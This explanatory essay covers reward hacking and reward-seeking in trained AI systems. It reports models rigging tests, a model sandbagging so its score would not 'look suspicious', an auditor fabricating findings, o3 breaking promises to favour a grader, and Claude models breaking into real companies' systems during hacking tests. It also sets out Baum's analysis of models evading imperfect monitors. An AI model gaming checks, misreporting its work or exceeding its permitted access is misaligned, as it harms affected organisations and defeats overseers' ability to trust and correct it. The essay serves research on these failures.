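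Bostrom's imaginary RatioBot came with a list of values, but developers don't write goals directly into a trained AI system. They choose a scoring rule, and training reinforces the behavior that scores well under it. The parable needs only a stated objective and an intended goal, but a trained system also has whatever it has learned to pursue, which may match neither.

### The boat and its successors

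In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a player with a high score would also finish the race. Much like the circling bicycle of 1998, the program learned to circle in a lagoon, where it could hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

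Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, thinks such cases are a poor guide to current models. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. *Reward hacking*, the usual name for specification gaming in trained systems, means scoring well by doing something the designers didn't intend. *Reward-seeking* means working out what would score well and doing it. A model that writes software might do either, both or neither.

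| | Works out what would score well | Doesn't think about the score |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended behaviour | Rigs the tests of its code because it expects this to pay | The boat |
| Intended behaviour | Leaves the tests alone because it expects a grader to catch it | Simply writes working code |

The boat had no representation of reward, so it could only repeat actions that had already earned reward. The two models in the bottom row look identical while the grader is evaluating them.

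By 2026 reward hacking was common. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current systems as routinely rigging tests, training on the test data and playing down problems to score well. Other cases appear in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a paper by researchers at Apollo and OpenAI. METR, which evaluates AI models before release, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a model that, unlike the boat, could consider how its score would look. It obtained the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

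In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to question other models and report hidden faults. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for identifying a fault they had planted. The auditor learned to exploit these rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and included some models without hidden faults. The auditor kept a nearly perfect score for avoiding false alarms, and its audits were slightly better than those of Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model.

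Rosu and Wang changed what they measured instead of forbidding one trick at a time. Charles Hitch, who distrusted criteria that needed constant patching, would probably have approved. People can repair a wrong objective if they notice it. But Rosu and Wang could check the auditor's reports because they had planted the faults themselves, while the developers of a new model have no list of its faults to check against.

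### Whom the model is trying to please

A model may keep its promises because its developers want it to or because it expects promise-keeping to score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these reasons by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader and measuring how differently the copies behaved.

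They started with choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. One copy trained on about 9,200 invented memos, articles and textbook passages, in which the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. The other copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. If $f$ is the use of double quotation marks, the measure is

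$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The first term is how often a copy uses double quotation marks when the grader ($G$) likes them and the other party ($D$) doesn't. The second is how often it uses them when the preferences are reversed. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The experimenters had to give the two parties conflicting preferences because, in early trials, a model that learned only one party's preference tended to infer that others shared it.

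They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents left out the grader and instead described conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. This time the documents described a grader that rewards finishing at any cost and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

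| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, the late version was also more honest than the early one, with broken promises falling from 24 to 9 per cent. A developer who tested only under that condition would have concluded that training was making the model more trustworthy.

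To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party (the user, the grader or the leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second reward hacker built from a different model.

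The results come from versions of o3 without the safety training that developers normally add, and mostly from programming tasks. The documents may also have influenced the models in ways the experimenters didn't intend. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This result counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning produces a reward-seeker, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, because the two models differ in so many ways.

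### Why seeking reward might spread

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a mathematical framework for how training makes a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

The mathematics resembles breeding. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait $z$ is

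$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}},$$

where $w$ is how strongly training reinforces each attempt and $\bar{w}$ is its average. The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait tend to get more reinforcement. Suppose 20 per cent of attempts have the trait, and training reinforces those 1.5 times as strongly as the rest. The share rises to about 27 per cent after one round and 94 per cent after ten.

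A trait can spread without being rewarded. In an experiment with small language models, only the quality of an action earned reward, but a trait that tended to accompany quality also spread. A trait that appeared in none of the attempts could not spread.

Variety in training environments matters because training reinforces a local trick only in environments where it works, but can reinforce reward-seeking, or working out what the grader wants, in all of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that training lasts 100 rounds and an approach becomes 15 per cent more common in each round where it succeeds. Every local trick starts out 10,000 times as common as reward-seeking. Which approach ends up most common then depends on how many environments the 100 rounds are divided among.

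| Environments | Rounds in each | Reward-seeking compared with a local trick, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 50 | About 1 to 9 |
| 20 | 5 | About 58 to 1 |

*Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model, similarly found that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking takes over. This is awkward for developers because varied training is also the standard way to fix a model that has learned a narrow trick. A boat trained on many courses, for example, would probably stop circling in one lagoon.

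The table treats reward-seeking as one habit that a model carries from task to task, which may be wrong. Højmark and colleagues expect it to depend on context, so that a model might think about graders when it writes code and about the user when it chats. The more reward-seeking differs between contexts, the less it gains from variety.

### Machines that know what people mean

Unlike the magic in the old tales, current language models mostly don't take requests literally. Someone who has no meat in the house and asks for a high-protein dinner can expect a recipe for lentils, not instructions for cooking the pet cat. A model can also explain what Mr. White left out of his wish in "The Monkey's Paw". In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already judge outcomes roughly as people do, and that earlier writers on AI risk had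 expected this to be much harder. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but used the rest of the essay to explain why later ones are still a worry.

The order of training strengthens the argument. Bostrom answered the objection from understanding by arguing that a machine might get its goal first and learn what people meant by it later, when it no longer had a reason to care. A language model learns what people mean while it is predicting text, before any grader scores its actions. Developers could therefore, at least in principle, train it to act on an understanding it already has.

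Yudkowsky answered Barnett that he had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and that the hard part was making it care. One of Højmark and colleagues' examples illustrates the difference on a small scale. A user asks a late version of o3 for a random odd number, and the request comes with stray data about a grader that rewards even numbers. The model isn't confused about what "odd" means, but it reasons that it should give an even number and returns 4. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often such things happen.

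Kevin Baum has an explanation for why training might produce this. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, starts from an incident in which an AI model made an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, despite safety instructions it seemed to understand. He considers a model that earns a reward for completing its mission and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Let $R$ be the reward and $P$ the penalty. The model completes the mission with probability $a$ if it obeys the rule and $b$ if it doesn't, and the monitor catches a violation with probability $p$. Breaking the rule pays on average if

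$$(b - a)\,R > p\,P.$$

If $R = 10$, $P = 20$, $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.9$, obeying is worth 4 points. If the monitor catches half of all violations, breaking the rule is worth $9 - 10 = -1$, so training favours obedience. If the model gets better at avoiding the monitor and $p$ falls to 0.1, breaking the rule is worth $9 - 2 = 7$. More training could then make the model less safe, even though the rule, reward and penalty stay the same.

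Baum argues that such incentives lead a model to treat a safety rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what its developers want. Teaching it the rules separately may not help, because a model that can tell safety lessons from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only in the lessons. Arthur Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions are its programmer's, "as specified in advance", fails here in an unusual way, because the developers did specify the rule.

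OpenAI's researchers found some evidence that training can also strengthen good traits. They built a set of realistic conversations that test whether a model keeps traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure to drop them, and used a small amount of this material in reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues' honesty test shows that it is difficult to tell a model that has become honest from one that has learned that a particular grader rewards honesty.

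### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during tests of their hacking ability. Each test required the model to find a piece of secret information, the "flag", on another machine in a fictional network, but did not specify a method. The instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access. This was false because somebody had misconfigured the test environment.

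The stated objective was to get the flag, and the intended goal was to get it from the fictional network. Part of the fault was therefore incorrect information, like the vinegar entry in George Dantzig's diet program. A person who had heard that everything on the screen was fictional might have done some of the same things.

The false statement doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which also covers a fourth case, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It called the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to hide it. At least one model recognized that its target was real and stopped without prompting. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Anthropic calls this the behaviour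 it most wants to see, and warns against drawing firm conclusions from isolated incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online.

The first three incidents came from six test runs, according to TechSpot, out of 141,006 that Anthropic had reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. That rate isn't the chance that a model will attack a real system when it encounters one, because the review covered every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the total doesn't show how many of those runs gave it a real system to attack.

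Critics have offered more ordinary explanations. One commentator quoted by Constellation Research thought it unclear whether models were escaping on their own, since people had prompted the attacks. *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026), a newsletter illustrated with a drawing of Yudkowsky as a paperclip optimizer, notes that some people see the companies' admissions as publicity stunts or as proof of slapdash security. The security was clearly at fault, and TechSpot reports that Anthropic called the incidents a "failure of operational security". Bad security explains how the models got out of the test, but it doesn't explain why they carried on once they had evidence that they were out.

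Meinke attributes the attack on Hugging Face, in which the models also took over an internal cluster of computers used for evaluations, to reward-seeking. He argues that those actions were almost certainly never rewarded in training, so the models must have worked out for themselves that such actions would help. This behavior is closer to that of Minsky's chess player than the boat's is, because the boat only repeated what had already earned reward and could not have arrived at a new strategy like taking over computers. This is one researcher's interpretation, and other motives could produce the same actions.

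In each of these break-ins, a competent machine pursued its task too far. Much as Wiener had warned that criticism might come too late, Anthropic identified the first three only afterward, when it went back through its records. The break-ins were smaller in scale than the parable, and Anthropic's account of its own four cases gives no sign that a model was protecting a long-term plan. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

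### The Riemann hypothesis, without the catastrophe

In Yudkowsky's 2001 example, a machine converts the solar system into computers to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with Claude, without the destruction described in the example.

*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge directed the work. He began in an easier setting, then moved to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with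 several different checking programs.

This disproves the idea, which a careless reader might take from the old story, that asking for a proof is dangerous in itself. It doesn't test Yudkowsky's more dangerous version, in which the machine values only the proof and is free to gather resources. Claude was helping a mathematician who chose the direction of the search, and it had learned a great deal besides mathematics.

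An earlier failure is arguably better evidence. In August, Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which places all the important zeros of a certain function on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros. Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis but raised that figure to 67.2 per cent. The machine in the story also can't find a proof with the computers it has, but it takes more computers instead of stopping at a partial result. It is still unknown whether a model with a narrower goal and more freedom than Claude would have stopped there too.

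Mathematics also suits a machine that optimizes, because the objective can be stated exactly. A grader can misjudge an essay or an audit, but it is very hard to get a false step past several proof checkers. People still need to check the statement of the theorem, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement would also pass. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, made this point on the day of the announcement. Any gap between the stated and intended goals would be in that statement, which is short and which experts can read.

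Even so, mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and the checkers don't score that. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Someone reading 100 pages every working day would need about ten years to finish it. This harms nobody, and people may yet extract the ideas, but it fits the pattern Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described, with the scored attribute at its maximum and an unscored one close to its minimum.

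### Stories in the training data

Wiener and Asimov did not have to consider how their stories might affect a machine's behaviour, because no machine was trained on them at the time. Language models now learn from vast collections of text, some of which describes AI deceiving, disobeying or destroying its makers. Some researchers have therefore asked whether a model might learn from such writing how an AI is supposed to behave.

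Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of this in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). They generated two sets of documents, one describing Claude as often gaming its rewards and the other as never doing so. Neither set included demonstrations of the behaviour. Models trained on the first set flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally overwrote the tests for their own code. Ordinary training in helpful and honest behaviour then removed the worst of these effects, though slight traces remained in how the models reasoned about reward.

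For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The larger benefit came from adding good examples, so developers who worry about the influence of stories like "With Folded Hands" may not need to remove them all from the training data.

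Højmark and colleagues wrote their documents about what graders and users prefer and left out any description of AI models acting on those preferences, since a model might simply have imitated the description. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, even the set in which the grader rewards finishing at any cost. They suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent, whatever the text claimed about it. If that is right, the subject of a story could matter as well as its plot, and a cautionary tale might not affect a model in the direction its author hoped.

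These experiments used far more concentrated material than a model's usual training data. Thousands of documents that repeat one claim may change a model's behaviour even if a few novels among billions of pages would not. The models in Tice's experiment were also small by current standards, and a model's choice of answer in an imagined scenario is easier to influence than its conduct over a long task. None of the experiments used the stories of Wiener, Williamson or Bostrom by themselves, so they can't show whether stories about machines that obey too well have a different effect from stories about machines that revolt.

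A machine can also go wrong without learning from stories. The program that steered the boat in 2016 learned from a video game and its score, not from any text about AI.
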